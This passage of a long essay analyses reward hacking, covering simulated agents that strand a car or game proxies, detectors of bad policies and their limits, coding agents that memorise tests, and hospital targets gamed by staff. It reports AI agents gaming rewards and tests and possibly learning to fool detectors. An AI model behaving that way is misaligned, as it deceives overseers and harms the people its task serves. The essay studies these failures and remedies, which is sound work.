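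With these speeds, stopping the car raises the mean speed only if there are more than nine cars on the highway, so this proxy could work well on a quiet road but fail at rush hour. The result also depends on how long the simulation runs. If it ended after 200 seconds and recorded that as the stuck car's time, the mean journey would be 95 seconds, and even the supposed true reward would be higher with the car left on the slip road.

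In Pan and colleagues' simulation, small networks merged the controlled cars by slightly slowing the traffic. Larger ones stopped them on the slip road.

### Sudden changes as agents become more capable

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. For four of the five harmful proxies, the true reward dropped sharply at some size as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call this a *phase transition*. It makes extrapolating from small models unreliable, because the trend among agents that merge is of little use for predicting the results of an agent that doesn't.

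An abrupt change is easier to understand in the merge example, because a car either joins the highway or stays off it. It is harder to explain why the small networks never learned to stop the car, which seems no more difficult than merging. The threshold may depend on chance differences in training at each size, as well as on what a network of that size can learn.

The team also varied three other kinds of capability. When they trained a Riverraid agent for longer on a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, and then the true reward fell. This appears to be the same proxy that did no harm when they varied network size, so the count of four harmless proxies depends on which kind of capability is tested.

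In the traffic simulator, the researchers varied the precision of the agent's actions by rounding its chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In the epidemic simulator, a higher rate of random testing gave the agent better information about infections. The true reward fell slightly, while the proxy reward again stayed similar. These two results are weaker evidence that stronger optimisation causes harm, because the agents didn't get better at maximising the proxy.

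### An early lockdown that counts as a failure

In the epidemic simulator, the harmful proxy counted infections and the severity of restrictions but left out the political cost. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions before many people were ill, which kept average intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low.

Many health ministries would welcome that result, but Pan and colleagues counted it as a failure because their true reward also penalises strict rules when the public can see few signs of infection. They argue that such rules could provoke unrest.

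The experiment shows what could happen to a government that cared about this cost and forgot to include it. A stronger planner would be more likely to find a plan that ignores public opinion. But nothing in the simulation shows that the people in the town were worse off under the early lockdown. Liu and colleagues used the same simulator to test robust optimisation. Their proxy gives infections a weight of 10, restrictions 0.1 and changes in the rules 0.01, and their true reward adds political cost with a weight of 10. The units differ, so equal weights don't make infections and political cost equally important. But researchers chose the weight on political cost, and if it were low enough, the early lockdown would count as a success.

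I think the stranded car is a much better example of misalignment than the early lockdown. Almost anyone who asked for faster traffic would object to how the agent achieved it, while a health minister who asked for few infections and light restrictions might approve of the lockdown.

### Insulin with the rewards reversed

The result of the insulin experiment depends even more on the choice of true reward. Pan and colleagues trained agents to reduce the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and used the expected cost of treatment as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency hospital visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall, so it counted as a failure under the true reward.

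Some patients ration insulin because they can't afford it, so a reward that ignores cost could serve them badly. But the result depends on the price, because the same doses would count as a success if insulin were cheap enough. The paper's own summary lists the aim of this task as minimising health risk, which is the proxy reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles in the same simulator, taking the patient's health as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the proxy. They found that agents trained to save money did great damage to health. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used both kinds of objective as "ground truth" in separate tests. One of their two ground truths for traffic is mean speed, the proxy that led to the stranded car. That suits their study of learned rewards, but it also shows that the "true" reward in these benchmarks is only the one the researchers chose for the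 test.

Almost any two conflicting goals would produce a similar reversal, since pursuing either without limit will eventually damage the other. The reversal counts as reward hacking only if the proxy is also a plausible stand-in for the true goal. The cost of insulin passed Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation test.

### What the reruns add

Laidlaw and colleagues also reran the traffic and epidemic tasks. The misspecified reward used mean speed in the traffic task and omitted political cost in the epidemic task. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

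| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

The base policy imitates the standard model of human driving in the traffic simulator, a mixture of hand-written plans and real governments' strategies in the epidemic simulator, and a conventional controller in the insulin simulator. Agents trained on the proxy did much worse than the base policy in every simulator, so the harm doesn't depend on one team's training runs.

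Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings partly to make sure that hacking would occur, which makes sense for testing remedies but means the reruns can't show how common such harm is. They also used a single network size in each simulator, so their results don't test the phase transitions. The size of the traffic loss also means little, because a stranded car's commute grows for as long as the simulation runs.

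These benchmarks can show that a plausible proxy can fail, and how. They also let researchers measure whether a remedy recovers a known reward. But five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often proxies fail in practice, because Pan and colleagues deliberately made all nine proxies faulty. Benchmarks also can't show that real people hold the objective that researchers define as true. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests its remedy with preferences that a formula generates from the true reward, and real patients and voters may be less consistent.

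### A proxy can look good before training

Pan and colleagues checked whether their proxies failed because they were only weakly related to the true reward. They measured the correlation between the two over 30 simulated runs, using one version of each agent from the first 1% of training and another from the point where it scored highest on the proxy. The correlation was lower for the later version but usually still strong and positive, even for some proxies that led to reward hacking.

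The exception was mean speed as a stand-in for commute time, where the correlation was negative. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation for the same pair when the controlled cars imitated human drivers. One team calculated the correlation over whole runs and the other over individual moments, but the difference in driving offers a simple explanation, since human drivers hardly ever stay on the slip road.

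A city that checked mean speed against its traffic records would therefore probably approve it as a proxy. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the most strongly correlated pairs of proxy and true reward showed no hacking, and the negatively correlated pairs showed the most. Correlation is thus informative if the designer can measure it under the behaviour that training produces.

### Comparing a suspect agent with a trusted one

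If the true reward is rarely visible, a developer needs another way to spot a bad agent. Pan and colleagues proposed comparing the agent with a *trusted policy*, one that people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. As the agent runs, the detector repeatedly measures the distance between the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action in the same situation. It then gives the agent a suspicion score based on either the average or the range of these distances.

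The team measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad agent a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing scores 50%. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger both measure the distance between probability distributions.

| Task | Bad agents | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
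| Merge, speed measured too locally | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed in place of commute | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. On each task, at least one detector reached 71%, but a developer without the true reward wouldn't know which one to trust. Averages may miss an agent that behaves normally most of the time but very differently at a few important moments, which could explain why the range did better on two of the tasks.

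These percentages also come from very few agents. The merge task with wrong weights has seven bad agents and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly raises the AUROC by almost five points. The paper also reports each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged agents that are bad with the share of bad agents that the detector flags. On the same merge task, all three detectors had a best score of 0.824, the score a detector would get by flagging all ten agents.

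The labels are also questionable. One member of the team judged each agent by comparing its true reward with that of the other agents, and left out ambiguous cases. The benchmark appears to include the traffic proxy that penalises acceleration too little. That proxy did no harm in the main experiment, yet most agents in both tasks with wrong weights are labelled "problematic". The label may therefore mean only that an agent did worse than the others it was compared with.

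Even with better data, a detector that measures distance from a trusted policy will also flag an agent that drives much better than that policy. Pan and colleagues add that if developers use a detector's output in training, the agent may learn to fool the detector.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a related limit for systems whose reward comes from an automatic checker. Suppose the checker approves 1,000 answers. They might all be correct, or 50 might be wrong. If the training record contains only the answers, the checker's verdicts and quantities calculated from them, it is identical in both cases. A monitor that uses only this record must raise the alarm equally often in each case, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. To do better, it needs outside evidence, such as human checks of some answers.

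### Do stronger agents hack more?

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to increase as developers used more computing power. Results from more recent experiments with language models are more mixed.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by having them build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents did extremely well on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for models that ranked lower on a general-knowledge test, but even the strongest models had one.

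This gap measures more than hacking. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is clearly hacking. But a weak model that builds each feature properly and can't get them to work together also has a large gap, and that looks more like incompetence. Zhao and colleagues found that letting agents revise their programs for longer didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. A stronger model and a longer search are both forms of optimisation power in Pan and colleagues' sense, but they had different effects here.

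*EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less. On ambiguous problems, however, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate. According to the paper, hacking may not be declining, only moving to harder tasks as models improve.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) offers evidence that problem difficulty affects whether models return to reward hacking. In its training runs, small language models solved problems honestly for a period and then went back to hacking. On easier problems, one of two models stayed honest, but the other, which solved fewer problems correctly, still went back to hacking. The researchers then limited how many correct answers could influence each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

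These findings are compatible with the merge example, in which a car is left stranded. A correct program passes all the tests, so a model that can write one gains nothing by cheating. But stopping the merging car produces a higher mean speed than letting it in, however skilfully the agent drives, so more skill doesn't remove the incentive. Capability should therefore reduce hacking when honest work can earn the highest proxy reward, and increase it when only an exploit can. Many proxies in traffic and public policy are probably of the second, more dangerous kind, because they omit something that a planner can sacrifice to raise the reward.

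Hacking can also begin suddenly without any change in model size. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five language models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden solution. Three of them hacked, often only after several games, so a short test could easily miss the behavior. Once a model had hacked, it almost always did so again.

Pan and colleagues cautioned that phase transitions come with little warning. *SimHack* (2026) is more encouraging, because it predicts, before a training run starts, when detectable hacking will begin. It learns the pattern from reference runs and applies it to models of other sizes and to other training settings. The paper presents the method as a way to estimate when hacking will start and to compare the risks of different training plans, and doesn't claim that it reproduces every detail of training.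 Its tests don't cover traffic or epidemics, where a developer would first need reference runs in a simulator realistic enough to contain the same exploits as the real system.

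## Official targets as evidence from outside machine learning

Health services have long rewarded hospitals and doctors for improving measures of outcomes such as death and loss of sight, and researchers have checked some of the results against death records. Because real patients suffer these outcomes, a critic has much weaker grounds here than in the simulated experiments to object that researchers chose the true reward and that a different choice would have turned some failures into successes.

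### Eight minutes for an ambulance

From 2001, the English health department gave hospitals and ambulance services an annual star rating based on about 50 targets, including a few key ones. A poor rating publicly embarrassed an organisation, and its managers could lose their jobs as a result. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compared the reported results with inspections, audits and patient surveys.

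Under a target set in 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some services managed only about 40%. After this became a key target in 2002–03, even the worst service managed nearly 70%.

Part of this reported improvement was not real. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In uncorrected records, the number of responses falls gradually at longer times, while the corrected records have a spike at eight minutes. Services also defined life-threatening calls differently, with some classifying under 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening and others over 50%. Some services allegedly moved depots from the countryside into towns, which would bring more calls within eight minutes but leave rural patients waiting longer.

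The worst documented harm came from a target for outpatient appointments. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

The other countries of the UK had no star ratings, so they serve as a rough comparison group. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was reported to have waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Auditors found that nine English hospital trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. England had about a million people on its lists, so the known cases are too few to explain the difference, but nobody audited the figures systematically. Bevan and Hood concluded that the true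 size of the improvement was unknown. Bevan later argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that the targets had brought real improvements in care.

### Four hours in the emergency department

Another target required emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer than that. By the spring of 2004, the official figure was 5.3%.

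Hospitals found several ways to inflate this figure. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials measured performance. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them in time, which stopped those ambulances from answering other calls. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported this. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so patients' accounts also suggest some improvement.

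In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2019), the economists Gruber, Hoe and Stoye found that the target probably saved lives. They couldn't compare hospitals with and without the target, because it applied to every hospital and no systematic data on waits existed from before it began. Instead, they estimated its effect from a spike in departures just before four hours, in records of 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of patients who left within three hours or after more than six hours and 40 minutes, where they assumed that the target had no effect. They then used the curve to estimate when the remaining patients would have left without the target. By this estimate, the target shortened those patients' stays by an average of 21 minutes.

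Estimating the effect on deaths takes another step, because the target also changes which patients leave before the deadline. Suppose that, without it, 2% of patients who leave in the fourth hour die within 30 days, and 4% of those who stay longer. If the target moves some of the second group forward, so that they make up a quarter of fourth-hour departures, the expected death rate in that hour becomes

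0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 4% = 2.5%.

If the observed death rate is 2.15%, the target has cut deaths by 14%. Gruber and colleagues' actual estimate is also 14%, or about 0.4 percentage points. The reduction was slightly smaller in absolute terms after a year, which suggests that most of the people saved were still alive.

The calculation assumes the patients moved forward are typical of those who would have stayed longer. The two groups were similar in age and in how often they came by ambulance. The moved patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. The method holds staffing and computer systems fixed, so it estimates the effect of the deadline rather than of everything hospitals changed to meet it.

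The same data show that doctors distorted their decisions to meet the target. Admissions rose by 12%, but the extra patients received no detectable extra treatment on the wards, which suggests that many were admitted only to stop the clock. The extra admissions raised spending by about 5%. Even so, the target cost only about $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming that each person saved lived one more year.

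Shorter waits seem to explain the benefit better than the extra admissions do. Deaths fell most among patients with severe diagnoses, whose waits fell most but whose admissions rose no more than other patients'. Deaths also fell by about the same amount on days when crowded wards limited extra admissions. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers caution that this comparison isn't causal. Another study, of more than five million patients in England, also linked longer waits to more deaths. It found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours after arrival, as reported in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*.

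### Penalties for patients who come back

In 2010, the United States announced a programme to penalise hospitals whose patients too often returned within 30 days of discharge. It initially covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and penalties began in October 2012. Penn LDI's *A note on conflicting studies* puts them at about $500 million a year. Gupta (2020), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, gives the formula, which amounts to

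penalty rate = sum over conditions of max(0, r − 1) × b / B,

where r is the hospital's readmission rate divided by the rate expected for its patients, b is its revenue from Medicare (public insurance for older Americans) for that condition, and B is its total Medicare revenue. A hospital with 10% too many heart-failure readmissions, which earns 5% of its Medicare revenue from heart failure, loses 0.5% of its Medicare payments.

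Deaths don't appear in this formula, and a patient who dies at home can't be readmitted. A hospital could reduce its penalty by treating patients better or by turning away people who needed to come back. It could also keep a returning patient under "observation", since Medicare's measure counts only inpatient stays. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* examines this gap.

Readmissions fell, but researchers disagree about the effect on deaths. In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) studied 8.3 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. They compared how the death rate within 30 days of discharge changed before and after the program was announced. For heart failure, the rate rose by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the announcement and by 0.49 points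 between the second of those periods and the one after the announcement, a difference of 0.22 points. The difference for pneumonia was the same, while heart attack deaths fell. Most of the increase was among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were keeping sick people out. But deaths within 45 days of the original admission did not rise significantly relative to the earlier trend for any of the three conditions.

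Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, used similar records but looked for a change in the monthly trend when the program was announced or when the first penalties began. They found no significant change in the trend for deaths after discharge. The two studies' heart failure results may still be compatible. Khera and colleagues' 95% interval includes a steepening of the monthly trend by up to 0.015 points, which over a 30-month period would raise the average death rate by about 0.22 points, the same as Wadhera and colleagues' estimate. The pneumonia results conflict, because the interval includes an increase in the average death rate of only about 0.03 points.

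Khera and colleagues also report a worrying pattern that their conclusion doesn't address. Deaths in hospital from heart attacks and heart failure had been falling steadily, but the decline almost stopped after the announcement and resumed when the penalties began. Hospitals may have stopped admitting milder cases, which would make the remaining patients sicker on average and could slow the decline even if nobody's care got worse.

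Neither study had a control group. Gupta compared hospitals that the penalty affected to different degrees, which isolates its effect better. The published version, Gupta (2021), attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalty and finds that heart attack deaths also fell. Better care accounts for about half of the effect. The other mechanism he studied is a change in which patients hospitals admit.

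The programme therefore probably didn't increase deaths from heart attacks, but its effect on deaths from heart failure remains unresolved. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* found heart-failure deaths above the projected level among white patients but not clearly among black patients, and no significant excess of pneumonia deaths in either group. *Trends in Mortality After Incident Hospitalization for Heart Failure Among Medicare Beneficiaries* found small increases in deaths after discharge in the first half of 2008–2018 and small decreases later, while the penalties were still in force. This makes a large and lasting harm unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller or temporary one.

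### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent premature heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed these extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs prevented deaths.

The trial first gave patients a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra heartbeats, then randomly assigned only those for whom it worked to receive either that drug or a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every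 21 patients treated. In a follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, 17 of 665 patients died in the first two weeks of treatment, compared with 3 of 660 who didn't receive it.

The drugs did suppress the extra heartbeats, and nobody manipulated the recordings. The extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart, but suppressing them didn't repair the damage, and the drugs could themselves trigger a fatal rhythm. Because the drugs were assigned at random, this is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that improving a measure can kill people.

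Medical researchers call a measure like this a *surrogate endpoint*. It needs the same assumption as the surrogate index, that a treatment affects the late outcome only through the early one. Torcetrapib violated this assumption too. The drug raised "good" cholesterol by 72%, but in a trial of about 15,000 people, 93 of those taking it died, compared with 59 of those not taking it. Blood pressure has a much better record, because drugs that lower it in different ways all tend to prevent strokes. If changing a surrogate in several different ways also changes the outcome, the surrogate is more likely to be a cause of that outcome than one that has only been observed alongside it.

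### Health spending as a measure of need

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used the prediction as a measure of need.

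The software predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients. But black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that qualified a patient automatically, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Choosing equally sick patients from both groups would have raised the black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

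In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is an ontological error, because the algorithm used cost as a proxy for health. Unlike the hospital targets, this proxy was flawed before anyone acted on it. Patients weren't trying to change their scores, and no drug had broken a previously valid link between the proxy and the outcome. Predicting cost more accurately would have left the bias in place. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%.

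The programme's stated purpose was to help patients with the greatest needs, and by that standard the software picked the wrong people. An insurer that ran the programme only to save money might reasonably argue that cost was close to its true reward.

### What a trained agent could reproduce

Bevan and Hood use "gaming" to mean both falsifying records and neglecting whatever has no target. It helps to separate the two here, because an agent can neglect what has no target even if it cannot alter the records.

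| Cause of failure | Example | Could a trained agent reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming: the record improves but the service doesn't | Ambulance times "corrected" to under eight minutes | If its actions can affect the record |
| Shifted effort: work moves from unmeasured tasks to measured ones | Cancelled follow-up eye appointments | Yes, if the tasks compete for resources |
| Broken causal link: the measure improves but the outcome doesn't | Heart drugs in CAST | Yes, if it can change the measure in a new way |
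| Biased measure: the proxy misstates some people's needs | Health spending | Yes, even with little optimisation |

The readmissions programme doesn't fit in one row of the table because hospitals can lower their recorded readmissions in two ways. They can game the measure by relabelling a returning patient's stay as observation, or they can improve care after discharge, which was the programme's purpose.

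People can shift their effort toward a target without being dishonest. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this shift occurs whenever a proxy omits something that uses the same limited resource as what it measures. The eye clinic fits the model closely, since appointments were limited and the target omitted follow-up care.

How an agent can game a measure depends on what it controls. A driving policy that only steers and brakes can't edit a crash report, but an epidemic planner that controls the testing budget could lower recorded infections by testing fewer people. Pass marks create a milder problem, which can arise even when the agent can't affect the records. If a driving benchmark accepts any time to collision above 1.5 seconds, an agent gets no credit for leaving more time, just as an ambulance service with an eight-minute target got no credit for arriving in six.

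### People who resist a bad target

One objection to this comparison is that hospital staff have motives of their own, some of which make gaming worse. Managers want to keep their jobs, and they may hold back when they are doing well because they expect officials to raise next year's target, as Soviet factory directors notoriously did. An agent trained on a fixed reward has no career or leisure to protect, so evidence of this kind of gaming doesn't apply to it.

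Motives other than meeting targets protect patients. In 2000, St George's, a London hospital trust, reported its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and suspended the operations before the government could act. Gruber and colleagues expect emergency doctors to treat a patient with a knife wound immediately, whatever the target, because they care about keeping people alive. An artificial agent has this kind of restraint only if its designers provide it through the reward, a fixed rule or training on human behaviour.

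Secrecy is also harder for an institution than for an agent, which needs nobody's cooperation. A manager who wants to falsify response times needs the help of colleagues, any of whom might refuse or tip off an inspector. An agent can also search far more widely, trying millions of variations in a simulator, while a hospital tries a few tactics a year. But developers can stop an agent, rerun it under identical conditions and examine every action it took, which health ministers can't do with a hospital.

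Cases like these show that each kind of failure happens outside simulators, with serious consequences. They can't show how often proxies fail, because researchers and journalists pay more attention to targets that went wrong. The cases probably understate the danger from an agent that has many possible actions and optimizes only its reward, and overstate the danger from one that can do very little.

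### When targets worked

The four-hour target had advantages that the failed measures lacked. Waiting is dangerous for some patients, so shortening the wait helped them directly, whereas suppressing extra heartbeats didn't repair the heart. The most common way of cheating, a placeholder admission, was also fairly harmless, because it wasted money but still got the patient a decision sooner. Cancelling a follow-up eye appointment, by contrast, improved the figures by withholding care.

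Strong incentives mattered too. The ambulance target achieved little for years, until ratings and jobs depended on it. By 2011, a hospital that missed the four-hour target could lose about $300 for each late patient, roughly twice what it earned from an average visit. Stronger incentives also increase the pressure to cheat, so they help only when the easiest way to improve the measure is also good for patients.

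Staff also continued to care about outcomes that the target ignored, which is the hardest condition to reproduce in a trained agent. A hospital told to hurry can rely on its doctors to notice when hurrying would kill someone, but an agent rewarded only for speed would have no reason to slow down.

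## Ways to correct a reward or limit its optimisation

A designer who suspects a proxy is flawed can improve it or limit how far the agent optimises it. Researchers have tested both strategies in the simulators that Pan and colleagues used.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues therefore treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and not as the goal itself. By Bayes' rule,

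P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, training environment) × P(true reward).

The first factor on the right is large if the written reward leads to behaviour that also scores highly under the true reward in the environment the designer had in mind. Suppose engineers write a taxi's reward in a city where the roads never freeze. They would write the same reward whether they considered black ice harmless or disastrous, so an agent can't infer from it how bad ice is. An agent that takes this into account can avoid icy roads until it learns more.

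The approach assumes that the written reward works well in the environment the designer wrote it for. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that its benchmark tasks don't meet this condition. For example, rewarding mean speed leaves cars stranded on the slip road even in the simulator that reward was meant for.

### Learning a correction from comparisons

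Reward repair keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′),

where s is the state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. A neural network computes g, which starts at zero. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current repaired reward.
2. Run it in a simulator, and separately run a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of human drivers.
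3. Ask someone to compare runs of the agent with runs of the reference policy.
4. Refit g to all the comparisons so far.

The fitting step assumes that people usually prefer the run with the higher return, and make more mistakes when two returns are close. If R(A) and R(B) are the returns of runs A and B, the chance of preferring A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

Many corrections would fit the same answers. If people prefer a hesitant merge to a car that stops on the slip road, g could raise the score of the merge or lower the score of stopping. The method favours lowering, because it minimises

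prediction error + λ₁ × (squared corrections where the proxy ranked the pair correctly) + λ₂ × (squared corrections to the preferred run where it ranked the pair wrongly).

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so a lot of evidence can still override this preference for small, downward corrections.

The table adapts two small examples from the paper to the merge. Both examples have the same proxy but different true rewards.

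| Behaviour | Proxy reward | True reward, case A | True reward, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the slip road | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Merge smoothly | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Merge hesitantly (reference policy) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow early to open a gap | 3 | 2 | 10 |

In case A, one comparison is enough. The agent stops on the slip road, people prefer the hesitant merge to stopping, and the correction pushes the score for stopping below 5. The smooth merge now scores highest, so the next agent chooses it, although nobody has compared it with another option. If the correction had instead raised the hesitant merge above 10, the next agent would have copied the reference policy.

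In case B, the repair stops too soon. The next agent again merges smoothly, and people prefer this to the hesitant merge. The proxy already ranked those two correctly, so the proxy isn't corrected again, and the agent never tries the best behaviour. The paper describes a version that would explore further, but it couldn't be applied to the large simulators.

### How much feedback a repair needs

In each round, the researchers compared every run of the agent with every run of the reference policy.

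| Simulator | Runs from each policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 19 | 361 |
| Insulin | 39 | 1,521 |
| Epidemic | 79 | 6,241 |

After two rounds, repair produced a much higher true reward than any alternative in the epidemic and insulin tasks, and tied with the best alternative in the traffic task. In all three tasks, the agents eventually did better than the reference policy.

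Two rounds of the epidemic task take 12,482 comparisons, or about 208 hours of work if a person needs a minute to compare two simulated 192-day epidemics. A more efficient procedure could require far fewer comparisons, since each round involves only 158 different epidemics, and a consistent judge could rank them all with roughly 1,000.

Starting from a written reward reduces the feedback needed, because comparisons alone can leave the goal ambiguous. In a toy task, a robot was meant to water every tomato plant. A reward function learned from scratch, using about 1,800 comparisons, credited the robot every time it entered a square with a plant, instead of only the first time, so the trained robot stayed at one plant. Both rules fitted the comparisons because the better runs had always visited more plants.

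The written reward still has to contain some information. When the researchers replaced it with a random neural network in the tomato task, repair failed to reach good performance. But using a random reference policy made little difference to the results.

The largest gap in the evidence is that a formula, rather than people, supplied every preference. Laidlaw and colleagues report traffic returns that differ by tens of thousands of points between hacked and ordinary behaviour, and with gaps that large the formula would almost never give a wrong answer. The researchers tested noisier answers only in the tomato task. When they doubled the noise, so that a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time, performance fell.

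A repaired reward can also fail under stronger optimisation. New agents trained for longer on the repaired traffic and epidemic rewards did as well or better, but in the insulin task much longer training eventually made the results worse. The researchers advise training a new agent for no longer than the agents used during the repair, which seriously limits a company that plans to reuse a reward with more computing power.

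The paper proves that, once the agent's behaviour stops changing between rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The proof requires error-free comparisons of every possible pair of runs, based on how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour, whereas the experiments compared runs by total reward. The guarantee also depends on how good the reference policy is, so it is very weak if that policy is random.

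Reward repair is more systematic than the trial-and-error tuning common in driving research, because people judge the agent's behaviour and an algorithm changes the reward. But it still requires training an agent that exploits each flaw before anyone can correct it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

### Building a reward without running anything

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method that needs no simulator until the reward is finished.

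In its first stage, two copies of the language model Gemini 3 play a stakeholder and a facilitator in a scripted conversation. They list objectives that people might have, discard those that can't be measured from the available observations, and write a short program to calculate each remaining objective. For an epidemic, the resulting features might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The models also estimate the range of totals that each feature could reach over an episode.

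In the second stage, EARS draws random totals from these ranges. Each set of totals is an *imagined trajectory*, a summary of an epidemic that nobody has simulated and that may be impossible. EARS picks pairs that differ in at most two features and whose ranking is most uncertain given the earlier answers. A person or a language model then chooses the better one, and the answers determine the weights in

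reward = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

Suppose the two features are days of full lockdown and patient-days without a hospital bed. If a stakeholder would accept 80 more days of lockdown to avoid 250 patient-days without a bed, she considers a day of lockdown at most 3.1 times as bad as one such patient-day. If she would refuse 50 more days of lockdown to avoid 100 patient-days, she considers it at least twice as bad. These two answers narrow the ratio to between 2 and 3.1, a range that includes the 2.5 that Kompella and colleagues chose for PandemicSimulator.

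Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues score a learned reward by its *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which measures how closely it ranks a set of real simulator runs in the same order as the true reward:

coefficient = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

A score of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means reversed rankings. With 500 runs there are 124,750 pairs. A score of 0.85 means the two rewards agree on about 92% of them, and 0.27 means they agree on about 63%.

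The main baseline is *direct prompting*, in which a language model reads a description of the goal and writes the reward function. For EARS, a language model reads the same description and answers the comparisons. The description has two versions, one of which resembles what a careful stakeholder might write. The other is much more detailed, because a language model wrote it after seeing the true reward's code.

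| True reward | Direct prompting, realistic description | EARS, realistic description | Direct prompting, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: patient's health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost and survival | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Epidemic: no political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
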